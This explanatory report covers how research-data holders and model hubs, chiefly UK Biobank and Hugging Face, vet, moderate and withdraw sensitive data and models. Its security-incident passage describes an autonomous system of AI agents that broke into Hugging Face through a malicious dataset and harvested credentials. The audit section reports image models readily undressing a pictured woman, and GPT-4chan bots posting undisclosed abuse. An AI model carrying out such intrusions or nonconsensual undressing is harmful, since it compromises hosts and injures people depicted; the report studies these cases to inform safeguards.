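Holders of sensitive research data vetted users long before model hubs existed. PhysioNet, a repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hosts MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. To use it, researchers must confirm their identity, name a reference, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. The agreement forbids them from identifying patients or sharing the data, and requires them to report anything they find that might identify someone. In 2023 PhysioNet added a warning that sending records to an online chatbot can count as sharing them with a third party.

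Approved users can download the files. If PhysioNet ends the agreement, the user's obligations continue, but PhysioNet has no technical way to enforce them on the user's computer.

UK Biobank's controls go further. They follow the Five Safes, a framework that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee described these controls in a report (UK Biobank, 2026).

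| The Five Safes | UK Biobank's measures |
|---|---|
| Safe data | Staff remove names, addresses and health-service numbers, and withhold details such as rare occupations |
| Safe projects | The research must concern health and be in the public interest |
| Safe people | Researchers need a recognised institution and must pass background and sanctions checks |
| Safe settings | The institution signs a three-year contract; since 2024 nearly all new work has taken place on UK Biobank's cloud platform |
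| Safe outputs | Staff compare publications with the approved project, and the authors with the list of registered researchers |

Institutions must also report every year that they are complying, and UK Biobank can suspend those that don't. But from 2012 to mid-2024, the "safe setting" was usually the researcher's own computer system. Researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded participants' records and promised to delete them when their projects ended. Only whole genome sequences stayed on the platform from the start, because they were too large to send out.

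### How UK Biobank's data got out

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind a paper, and some who posted theirs on GitHub accidentally included UK Biobank records. UK Biobank's *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022) warned researchers about this, but the leaks continued. In March 2026 The Guardian reported dozens of exposures, including a file with millions of hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. Rocher and Morley report at least 80 legal takedown notices. The campaign group medConfidential complained in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that some of the data was still public months after UK Biobank first learned of the problem.

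The Guardian used two easily known facts to identify one participant, with that person's cooperation, which shows that identification is possible. UK Biobank's chief executive replied that there was no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly in 14 years (Collins, 2026). The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety, since someone who looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

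The next breach was deliberate. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, the Chinese company Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank or similar resources. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, including one that described tables covering all 500,000 people.

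UK Biobank traced the listings by comparing the sellers' samples with its own files. In one case, it matched coded participant numbers in a screenshot to numbers it had issued to a project at a Beijing hospital. At two other hospitals, the lead researchers said that someone not registered on the project, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. The Beijing case remains unexplained, because the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project in Shanghai.

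UK Biobank banned four hospitals, and Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but it can't independently verify much of what the hospitals told it.

The exports exposed a gap in the platform. From August 2024 it blocked downloads of UK Biobank's own files but let researchers download their results, without checking whether these files were altered copies of participants' records. The contract and training forbade exporting such copies, but the software didn't prevent it. UK Biobank's supplier monitored unusual downloads only after they had happened, and the Oversight Committee's independent risk expert said that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the tip-off.

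Stricter vetting alone would probably not have prevented a leak. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 94%, using the formula applied to model weights above.

### What UK Biobank changed

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and told researchers to expect it back in early May. It later planned to reopen in stages from September. By 22 October an outside security company had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for permission from the government and the health-data authorities, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes the dataset as reopening in stages. Much of the harm fell on honest researchers. The closure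 ended analyses midway, and some researchers reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines.

The main change is an "airlock", which holds each outgoing file until it has been checked for participants' records. Collins (2026) said in *UKB-RAP* that researchers would at first be unable to export any results. A manual check with limited capacity would follow, then an automated one in early 2027. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. One expert told the Science Media Centre that ending participant-level downloads was the most important reform.

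The Oversight Committee wrote that a breach like April's should no longer be possible once output checks are in place. If the checks work, they could plausibly stop someone from exporting a table of 500,000 people. It is less clear how they would handle a trained AI model. The committee warns that a user might prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and a checker can't spot this risk by looking for rows of data. An airlock also doesn't stop someone with a borrowed login from reading records on the screen.

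It also cannot affect the copies that researchers downloaded earlier. In April 2026 about 1,200 unfinished projects still held downloaded data under contracts due to end within a year. More worryingly, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted data after their contracts ended. Suspension is a weak threat to a team that has already finished its work. UK Biobank has now made the threat stronger by readmitting only institutions that have met their obligations on all their finished projects, so one team's failure to delete its data can keep its colleagues from regaining access. A confirmation does not prove that the data was deleted, though the committee also wants audits.

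UK Biobank now searches sites including GitHub and Hugging Face every day for leaked records. According to UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, software scans every version of each file for signs of leaked data, such as participant numbers. AI agents then examine the suspicious repositories, and people confirm the findings. The searches should shorten the time that accidental leaks stay online, but they can't find files sent privately.

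By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. This suggests that most volunteers tolerate the risk, or at least did not feel strongly enough to withdraw.

### Face datasets after their withdrawal

UK Biobank at least knows which institutions received its data. The creators of many image datasets kept no record of who received theirs, so they could do little more than take down the original page when critics objected.

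In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people, or datasets derived from them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs from the web of some 100,000 people. DukeMTMC contained surveillance video of people walking across Duke University's campus. The creators of both datasets withdrew them in 2019 after criticism over privacy and the use of such data for surveillance. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, stayed online.

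Researchers used the two withdrawn datasets and their derivatives in hundreds of papers published after the withdrawals. Some of these papers probably reported earlier experiments, since publication can take months. But the data also remained easy to get. Other people had posted copies, cleaned-up versions and models trained on the images, and taking down the original page did not remove these. The creators explained the withdrawals poorly, so a researcher who found a copy might not learn that the dataset had been withdrawn, or why.

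The count covers only published research. A company that trained a face-recognition product on MS-Celeb-1M would have had no reason to announce it, so actual use after withdrawal was probably higher.

Peng and colleagues conclude that ethical review before release isn't enough, because many problems appear only later, when others adapt a dataset or technology makes it more useful for surveillance. They want creators to maintain a dataset throughout its life by keeping its terms clear, tracking how people use it and leaving an explanation in place if they withdraw it. Conferences and researchers who reuse data would share the work, for example by checking whether a dataset's creators still stand behind it. Such checks would reach people who care about publishing in reputable venues. Maintaining a dataset this way would also take money and staff for many years, and the student who built it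 has often left the university by the time someone finds a problem.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows how much the careful withdrawal of a dataset can achieve. The German non-profit LAION released it in March 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, and users downloaded the images themselves. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators.

In December 2023 Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel used LAION's safety scores to pick out likely images, compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and found 3,226 suspected images. Outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped confirm 1,008 of them.

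The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million of the links, too few to find by looking through a sample. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprinting mostly detects material investigators already know about and many links no longer worked.

LAION took its datasets offline immediately and, in August 2024, released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links. Working with child-protection groups, it had removed 2,236 links that matched the groups' lists of known or suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION urged people to replace their old copies and offered data to help them clean datasets derived from the original.

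Research groups with lawyers had good reason to comply, because anyone who had downloaded the images might possess illegal material. LAION could not make others comply. Removing a link from the list also doesn't delete the image from the website that hosts it or from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

The models were harder to fix, because deleting an image from a dataset does not change weights already trained on it. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed its Hugging Face page for version 1.5 in August 2024, saying it was retiring old research models, but other people had copies.

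Retraining on the cleaned list would exclude the known images, but the model might still be able to produce such material. Thiel thought the abuse images probably influenced the models somewhat, but noted that a generator may also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. To prevent this, a developer would have to exclude much more than the confirmed images.

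### Letting people search a dataset they cannot download

Thiel could check LAION's list because LAION had released all of it to everyone. BigScience, an international research project coordinated by Hugging Face, tried to allow outside scrutiny without giving everyone a copy of its data. The project trained its open model BLOOM on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Researchers who wanted the text had to apply for access and agree to the project's ethical charter.

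People without access to the ROOTS corpus, which was used to train BLOOM, could still search it. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus et al., 2023) describes a search engine that finds exact phrases or passages similar to a query and returns short extracts, with personal details such as email addresses masked. Users can flag results they consider a problem. A novelist could check whether the corpus included a particular book, and a critic could look for racist text.

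The corpus is also easier to correct than a single large file, because BigScience assembled it from 498 smaller datasets. If the owner of one source objects, the project can withdraw that source and leave the rest available, though this would not undo BLOOM's training on it.

A search engine is a poor substitute for the data in some kinds of research. It finds only what someone thinks to search for, and it can't easily show how often a group of people appears in the corpus or how much of the text is duplicated. Masking may also miss unusual personal details. But a search engine serves people who want to know whether they are in the data, and an access form for researchers would normally exclude them.

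### Grading biological data by risk

The main danger from biological data is to people outside the dataset. Restricting a biological model does little good if others can train an equivalent one on public data, so some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous data as well.

*Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover new measurements that link changes in a dangerous virus to properties such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Vetted researchers would analyse these measurements in secure computing environments, much as UK Biobank's users do.

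Some evidence suggests that leaving out training data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and the model performed poorly on them. But Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, restored some of this ability by training Evo 2 further on already public sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Restricting access is therefore much more promising for unpublished experimental data than for data that thousands of laboratories already hold.

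The proposal faces several objections even for new data. Someone must judge how dangerous a dataset is before anyone knows what future models could learn from it, and two datasets that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A laboratory in a country without such rules could publish similar results. A state weapons programme could run the experiments itself, though this would cost far more than downloading the data.

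The most serious objection is that vaccine designers need the same measurements, sometimes urgently. If the platform holding the only accessible copy shuts down, they all lose access at once. UK Biobank expected its closure to last a few weeks, but it lasted for months. A similar closure during an outbreak would leave vaccine designers without the data.

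## How does moderation on a model hub work?

Model hubs mostly let people publish first, and staff look at an upload only when a scan, a complaint or a news story draws their attention to it. Hugging Face relies on its users for much of this moderation. UK Biobank, by contrast, vets a project before its researchers see any data.

### One report on Hugging Face

A user who objects to a model, dataset or Space can report its repository (the page and the files behind it) from a menu on the page. The user picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, something that doesn't work, or "other") and describes the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, submitting the report opens a public discussion on the page. Reports about a comment go to the company's moderation team instead.

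The owner of reported content gets the first chance to respond. Hugging Face asks owners to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports, especially when the person reporting has explained the problem. Staff can close a discussion that turns abusive. Reports must follow the site's rules, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms.

A public discussion works well for honest mistakes. An owner who forgot a warning label can quickly add it, and everyone can see the fix. Victims are poorly served by this process, because someone who found an adapter built from their own photographs would have to report it under their username and show other people where to download it.

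Hugging Face also accepts private reports, one of which concerned images in a Space's public gallery. Staff flagged the Space, which took it offline for visitors but let the owner keep editing it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the employee handling the case, no-mad, asked the owner to remove the images or add safeguards. The owner deleted the whole gallery, and staff restored the Space. The exchange was quick and courteous, but neither side mentioned changing what the Space could generate, so visitors may have been able to keep making similar images privately.

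If users flag something as high-risk, Hugging Face considers four measures.

| Measure | What changes | Who can still get the files |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its visibility | It drops down or out of trending lists and feeds | Anyone who finds the page |
| Ask the owner to gate it | Users must request access | Anyone the owner approves, or everyone who asks if approval is automatic |
| Ask the owner to make it private | The page disappears from public view | The owner and any collaborators |
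| Disable access | Staff block the files | Nobody, through that page |

The two middle measures are requests, but an owner who refuses knows that staff can disable access anyway. Asking for gating may achieve little unless staff also specify manual approval.

### How much users report

In June 2024, Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* (2024) counted 565 public reports across 774,384 models and datasets, or about one for every 1,370. Only 4% of the people who took part in reports about models were affiliated with the company. Community members closed most of the reports, which Hugging Face presents as promising evidence of self-governance.

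The "community members" in these figures include the owner of the reported model, so a closed report may mean that the owner fixed the problem or only that they dismissed the complaint. The count also leaves out Spaces and private reports. It probably misses many of the worst cases, because it covers only models and datasets that were still listed, and a report is hard to find once its page is gone.

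Users handle missing labels well. In one thread, a user asked for the "Not For All Audiences" label, and the owner replied "Sorry, added." Anyone can propose the label by suggesting an edit to the model or dataset card, but it takes effect only when the owner accepts the edit. The label triggers warnings, which users can turn off in their settings.

The label protects people from seeing sexual or violent material by accident, but it doesn't protect the people depicted in that material. People who download the files with a script never see the warning, and the label may help someone looking for sexual content to find it.

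### What users decide and what staff decide

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* had recorded no change to it by late October 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to make child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror" material. This duty is unusual for a website because it concerns what a file could produce as well as what it contains. The policy also bans all sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and content that reveals private information about other people.

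Staff can remove content, disable access to it, or suspend or close an account. ConductAtlas lists "unranking" content as a separate measure. An account owner who disagrees with a decision can email a complaint to the company's legal department or take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts. Copyright takedowns follow a separate procedure. If the account owner contests a takedown notice, the sender has 14 US business days to take legal action.

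Users do much of the work of spotting problems and persuading owners to fix them, while staff keep the power to punish. Users don't vote on whether a model stays up, and a model with a hundred complaints can remain online if staff think it complies with the hub's rules. Owners have more say than other users because they can label, gate or delete their own work at any time. Hugging Face said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that it would intervene in conflicts between users and owners "only when necessary".

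That division of labour is sensible for disputes between people acting in good faith, but less so when an owner has uploaded a harmful model on purpose, because a public discussion mostly gives them advance notice.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known dispute predates most of these procedures. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, released a language model called GPT-4chan on Hugging Face. Kilcher had further trained GPT-J, an existing open model, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board notorious for racism and antisemitism. Kilcher had also used the model to run bots that posted on the board about 15,000 times in one day, without telling its users that the posts came from bots.

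Critics and defenders argued on the model's discussion page. One critic reported entering a sentence about climate change and getting back an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Kilcher asked critics to name a concrete case of harm. The model had some research value, since it could help people study or detect hate speech. Kilcher also reported that it beat GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion and called the bot experiment inappropriate. The company first switched off the box that let visitors try the model in their browsers. It left the weights available for download, partly because the model card and Kilcher's video included warnings about the model's faults. Gating was the obvious compromise, but the feature was still in development. Staff later disabled access to the model altogether.

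Kilcher's warnings on the model card helped keep the model online for a while, but the card and the video also made it obvious what the model was. If someone had uploaded the same weights under a dull name with an empty card, staff might never have noticed them.

The notice that replaced GPT-4chan's files defined misuse as generating harmful content, such as hate speech or spam, on sites that prohibit bots. With suitable prompts, a person could also use GPT-J this way, yet it remained available. GPT-4chan differed in that it produced abuse with almost no prompting, and its creator had already used it on unsuspecting people. Because the rule in the notice applied equally to thousands of other models, staff had to weigh how GPT-4chan tended to behave and how it had been used.

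### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Moderators on a model hub can learn almost nothing about what a model will generate by looking at its weights, whereas a moderator on a social network can read a post and see whether it contains a threat. Hub staff can run the model, but they see only its answers to the prompts they try. They may not be able to run such tests for the worst material, because in many countries checking whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material would be a crime if the model produced any.

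Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, two academics who study platform regulation, compared how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai moderate the models they host. They describe AI systems as both containing content and serving as open-ended tools, which makes them among the hardest things for a platform to govern. A model that has memorised a patient's scan in some sense contains that scan, and a host could treat it like an illegal file. A general image-editing model is closer to a tool such as a camera, and banning it because some people abuse it would also deprive everyone else of it.

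Models that depict real people are hard to judge under Hugging Face's content rules. The site bans "Sexual Content used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent". But 404 Media pointed out in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that a model of someone's likeness makes sexual images only if a user chooses to make them. An adapter for an actor's face may produce nothing objectionable with one image generator and pornography with another, though neither the adapter nor the generator breaks the rule by itself.

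Moderators therefore rely on the name, description and sample images. These are good evidence when the uploader is advertising, as the maker of an "undressing" Space usually is, but an uploader who expects scrutiny can leave such evidence out.

Decisions made this way can look arbitrary. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* covered an incident from Gorwa and Veale's study in which Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but left similar models of Joe Biden online. A site that waits for complaints will tend to produce such results, because it may receive a complaint about one leader and not the other. Hugging Face had confirmed only weeks earlier that China was blocking its site, which made the removal look worse, whatever the reason for it.

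### Two ways to write a clearer rule

Since 2025, Civitai, a hub used mainly for image models, has banned models made to depict real people, whether or not anyone uses them for sexual images. This rule is simpler to enforce than Hugging Face's because moderators need to decide only whether a model depicts a real person, and they can usually check several sample images on its page. But the rule also forbids harmless parody and models that people make of their own faces. Hugging Face's rule is fairer to those users, but it depends on consent and later use, which its staff can rarely check.

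GitHub, a code-hosting site, tried to improve a difficult rule, its malware policy, by debating it in public. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's code demonstrating a working attack on Microsoft's email servers, which criminals were then attacking on a large scale. Security researchers routinely publish such code so that others can test their defences, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. That April, GitHub published a draft of a new policy and invited anyone to comment or propose changes.

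The policy GitHub adopted in June explicitly allows security research that others could misuse. It forbids using GitHub to directly support an unlawful attack that is causing technical damage, for example by storing the malicious program that the attack downloads. If attackers are widely abusing a piece of legitimate research, GitHub can restrict it temporarily, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It removes the research only as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

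This approach would work quite well on model hubs. It judges a file by its connection to current harm, for which there may be evidence, rather than by what someone might do with it. Gorwa and Veale list this kind of open policy-making among the industry's promising but limited practices, along with licences, access restrictions and automated moderation.

The main weakness of consulting the public on a draft policy is that some of the people affected are unlikely to take part. Security researchers had accounts on GitHub, understood its draft and stood to lose from a bad rule. A teenager whose classmates have made nude images of her is unlikely to comment on a hub's draft policy, or to know that the hub exists. A consultation about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would need to seek out victims and groups that represent them. A hub that belongs to a larger company, as Hugging Face will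 if Nvidia's purchase goes through, would also have to convince users that it isn't deciding hard cases to suit its owner.

### What automated scans look for

Hubs scan uploads automatically, mainly for threats to the computer that opens them. On Hugging Face, the security company Protect AI checks models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Other scans check for known viruses, and for passwords or access keys that an uploader accidentally left in a file.

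Malicious code is a particular problem in pickle, an older file format for models. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the model, and these can call functions on the user's computer, including ones that delete files or send data to a stranger. A scanner can list the functions without running them and flag any that aren't needed to rebuild a model. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the model's numbers and a short description of how they are arranged.

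These checks don't reveal what a model is for. An adapter for undressing people in images, saved as a safetensors file, would pass because it doesn't harm the computer that loads it.

Scans can also miss malicious uploads. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in that began with a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face's computers process uploads. A loader could run code supplied with the dataset, and the attacker was able to hide commands in a configuration file. The attacker then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, in more than 17,000 recorded actions.

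The attacker accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it closed both weaknesses. It did not say whether any scanner had examined the dataset. The case shows that a hub takes a risk just by opening an upload, so a scanner that runs or unpacks files needs to be isolated from everything else. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI tools that were monitoring its own systems for odd behaviour, not judging uploads.

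### What the law requires of hosts

Three laws now bear directly on hubs that host sexual deepfakes or the tools for making them.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for all hosts since 17 February 2024 | Let people report illegal content, decide promptly, and explain removals to the uploader |
| US Take It Down Act | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 | Remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies |
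| EU ban on nudification systems | In force since 2 December 2026 | Nobody may market, put into service or use such a system in the EU |

A host's duties under the Digital Services Act mostly begin when it receives a notice, and the Act doesn't require it to search everything it stores. If a notice is detailed enough to make the illegality clear, the host can no longer claim it didn't know about the content and risks liability for leaving it up. A vague public comment on a model's page may not meet that standard, so it matters that people can find the formal way to report content.

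Hosts must also publish figures on their moderation at least once a year, unless they are small companies. The European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* lists what these reports cover, including the number of notices received, the number of items taken down and the error rate of any automated moderation. Online platforms must also report how many disputes went to outside bodies and how many users they suspended for misusing the service.

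No such report from Hugging Face appears to be public. The company knows the rules, since it sent the Commission detailed comments on the draft reporting templates (Hugging Face, 2023). It warned that a single report of racist and sexist abuse could count as two notices. It also asked for separate measures of false alarms and missed violations, which is good advice because overall accuracy means little when violations are rare.

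Hugging Face keeps a public log of legal demands, *takedown-notices*. In July 2024 its index was 868 bytes, enough for perhaps a dozen entries, and the latest came from Rettighedsalliancen, a Danish group that represents copyright holders. The log shows who asks for removals on legal grounds, but not how many reports the company receives, how many it upholds or how long it takes to handle them.

The Take It Down Act is narrower. It covers intimate images and videos of identifiable people, including realistic AI-generated ones, and the removal request must come from the person depicted or someone acting for them. The subscription site Fanvue cited the Act as one reason for the removal procedure it announced eight days before the deadline, in *New Policy* (2026). If a model hub counts as a platform mainly for user-generated content, the Act would clearly matter for images in its galleries or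 datasets. It does not give victims the right to demand the removal of an adapter that could make more such images.

The EU ban applies to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It comes from an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), and the prohibition took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

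The EU ban on AI nudification apps could make a moderator's job easier because it isn't limited to tools that advertise undressing. Providers must also build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). An ordinary image-editing Space with no filter might therefore be unlawful even if its description is innocent. Moderators could check the Space's code for a filter instead of guessing at the author's motives. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit published in July, criticised Hugging Face for the lack of safeguards in its Spaces.

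How the ban applies to the host is less clear. It targets people who market, put into service or use an AI system. For a Space, that is most obviously its author, even though Hugging Face supplies the page and often the computing power. It is even harder to say how the ban applies to weights published on their own, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete system. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover prohibited practices, so an open-source licence doesn't shield a system from the ban.

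The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act may work best together. If the AI Act makes a Space unlawful, anyone can report it under the Digital Services Act, and Hugging Face then has to act on the notice no matter who counts as the provider. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the Commission mentioned both laws in July when it said it was examining findings about the site. The same day, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking the company what immediate and long-term steps it would take against sexual deepfakes.

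Enforcement of the ban depends partly on national authorities. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

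## How much prohibited material does moderation miss?

To work out what share of prohibited material Hugging Face's moderators miss, an outsider would need to know how much they remove and how much stays up. The company doesn't appear to publish either number. The next best approach is to search for material that breaks the rules and see how easy it is to find.

Journalists have more than once found prohibited material that moderators missed. The news site Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models for making sexual deepfakes, and the company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosted nudification tools aimed at a former Trump cabinet official and other senior US political figures. Such cases show that moderators miss some prohibited material, but the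 number of models a journalist finds doesn't show how many were missed in total.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, was more systematic in its July 2026 audit. Bouchaud and Semenzin searched for Spaces tagged "not safe for work" and found some built to undress a person in a photograph. They also found users' posts comparing undressing services by price and by how well the fake preserved the victim's face. The purpose of these pages would have been obvious to moderators, but the audit doesn't count them. Its three tests cover ordinary Spaces that don't advertise undressing, and each measures something different.

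### Filters in the code of popular Spaces

On 25 June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. For the Spaces that produced images or video, they had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code and judge whether the author had built in any moderation. This review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to the company published by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress.

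Only 3% of the Spaces, or about 15, checked images before showing them to the visitor. None checked the visitor's prompt or uploaded picture. Most Spaces with a filter used one supplied with Stable Diffusion, which examines the finished image and returns an error if it looks sexually explicit. Since that filter is free and already written, cost is unlikely to be the main reason so few Spaces have one.

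The 3% figure covers only what authors put in their own code. A Space may send requests to an outside company's image generator, and that company could block them on its own servers. The model may also have been trained to refuse. Hugging Face could have safeguards that don't appear in a Space's files. On the other hand, a filter in the code might not work. The language model could also have misread some of the code, and the audit gives no error rate for it.

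The sample leaves out private and gated Spaces, and it mixes tools with different risks. A Space that generates images from text can produce nude images of people who don't exist, which Hugging Face may allow. One that edits an uploaded photo is much more likely to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A separate figure for photo-editing Spaces would have been more useful.

### Whether the models comply

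A missing filter would matter little if the models couldn't or wouldn't produce sexual images, so Bouchaud and Semenzin's second test checked the models themselves. They took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by default on Hugging Face, and gave each one an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman with one plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine models did so.

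News reports often described this as a test of nine Spaces. The difference matters because a Space can add a filter to a model that would otherwise comply. The first test suggests that few do, but it covered a different set of Spaces, so the two results together don't establish that exactly seven of the top nine Spaces would have undressed the woman.

Nine models are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole site. If they were a random sample, seven out of nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 97%. The models weren't chosen at random, but they powered some of the easiest editing Spaces to find, so they are more relevant to someone casually looking to misuse a model than a random sample would be.

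Bouchaud and Semenzin didn't try to trick the models, so the two that refused might have complied with a cleverer request. The woman in the test picture was fictional, but this doesn't weaken the result much, since a model that undresses people in realistic pictures can't reliably distinguish real people from fictional ones.

Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, so refusal is feasible. But Google and OpenAI each control both the model and the service around it. On Hugging Face, the site, the model, the demo and the computing service may belong to four different parties. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) raises this as a problem for companies choosing tools. It also cautions that the audit does not show every model on the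 site to be unsafe.

### What visitors to a decoy asked for

In the third test, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image-editing Spaces that never produced an image. When visitors uploaded a picture and typed a request, the Space recorded the request and returned a generic error message. In a week the decoys collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's AI model Gemma 4 sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

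Some of the audit's percentages are shares of all requests and others are shares of sexual requests, so they are easy to misread. The request counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Type of request | Share given in the audit | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
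| Target a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 | 4.9% |

Women made up 95% of the people whom visitors wanted to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests concerned someone recognisable, such as a celebrity. The rest seemed to involve ordinary people, though Bouchaud and Semenzin couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. If most did, moderators can't rely on victims to report the tools, because a private person will rarely learn that a stranger has uploaded their photo to a Space.

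The decoys measured demand among the people who found them, which may differ a lot from demand across Hugging Face. Someone whom ChatGPT has refused has more reason to try an unfamiliar Space than someone who wants to remove a background, which almost any photo editor can do. The error message may also have inflated the share of sexual requests, since a persistent visitor could reword a request several times and each version would count. The researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

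Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not present their Spaces as sexual. That is reasonable for Spaces that advertise undressing, but the share could be lower on a well-known editor that thousands of people use to fix ordinary photos. Even if it were a tenth as high there, about one request in 14 would be sexual, and almost no Space in the first test had a filter to catch such requests.

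### 6.7% or 4.5%

In August, AI Forensics published a technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), with a lower figure for requests involving minors. It reported that the queries targeted children "in up to 4.5% of cases". Most of the difference probably comes from the denominator. The audit's 6.7% is a share of the sexual requests, or 4.9% of all requests, while the note seems to use all requests as its base.

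That leaves a gap of 0.4 percentage points, or about four requests. Rounding can't explain it, since the smallest values that round to 73% and 6.7% still give 4.8%. Applying the 6.7% only to requests to sexualise a pictured person gives 4.1%, which doesn't match either. The researchers may have reclassified a few requests after checking them again, which would be unsurprising because age is hard to judge from a photograph. The note doesn't explain the change.

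Both figures mean that around 50 requests for sexual images of minors reached a few unadvertised decoys in one week.

### Can Hugging Face filter its Spaces?

WIRED reported the audit on the day it came out and included a response from Hugging Face. According to the Joint Economic Committee's letter, which describes WIRED's report, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

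This point has some merit. Each Space runs a program written by its author, who decides how it receives prompts and where it sends images. Some Spaces pass the work to computers that Hugging Face doesn't run. A single filter for every prompt on the site would have to work with all these designs.

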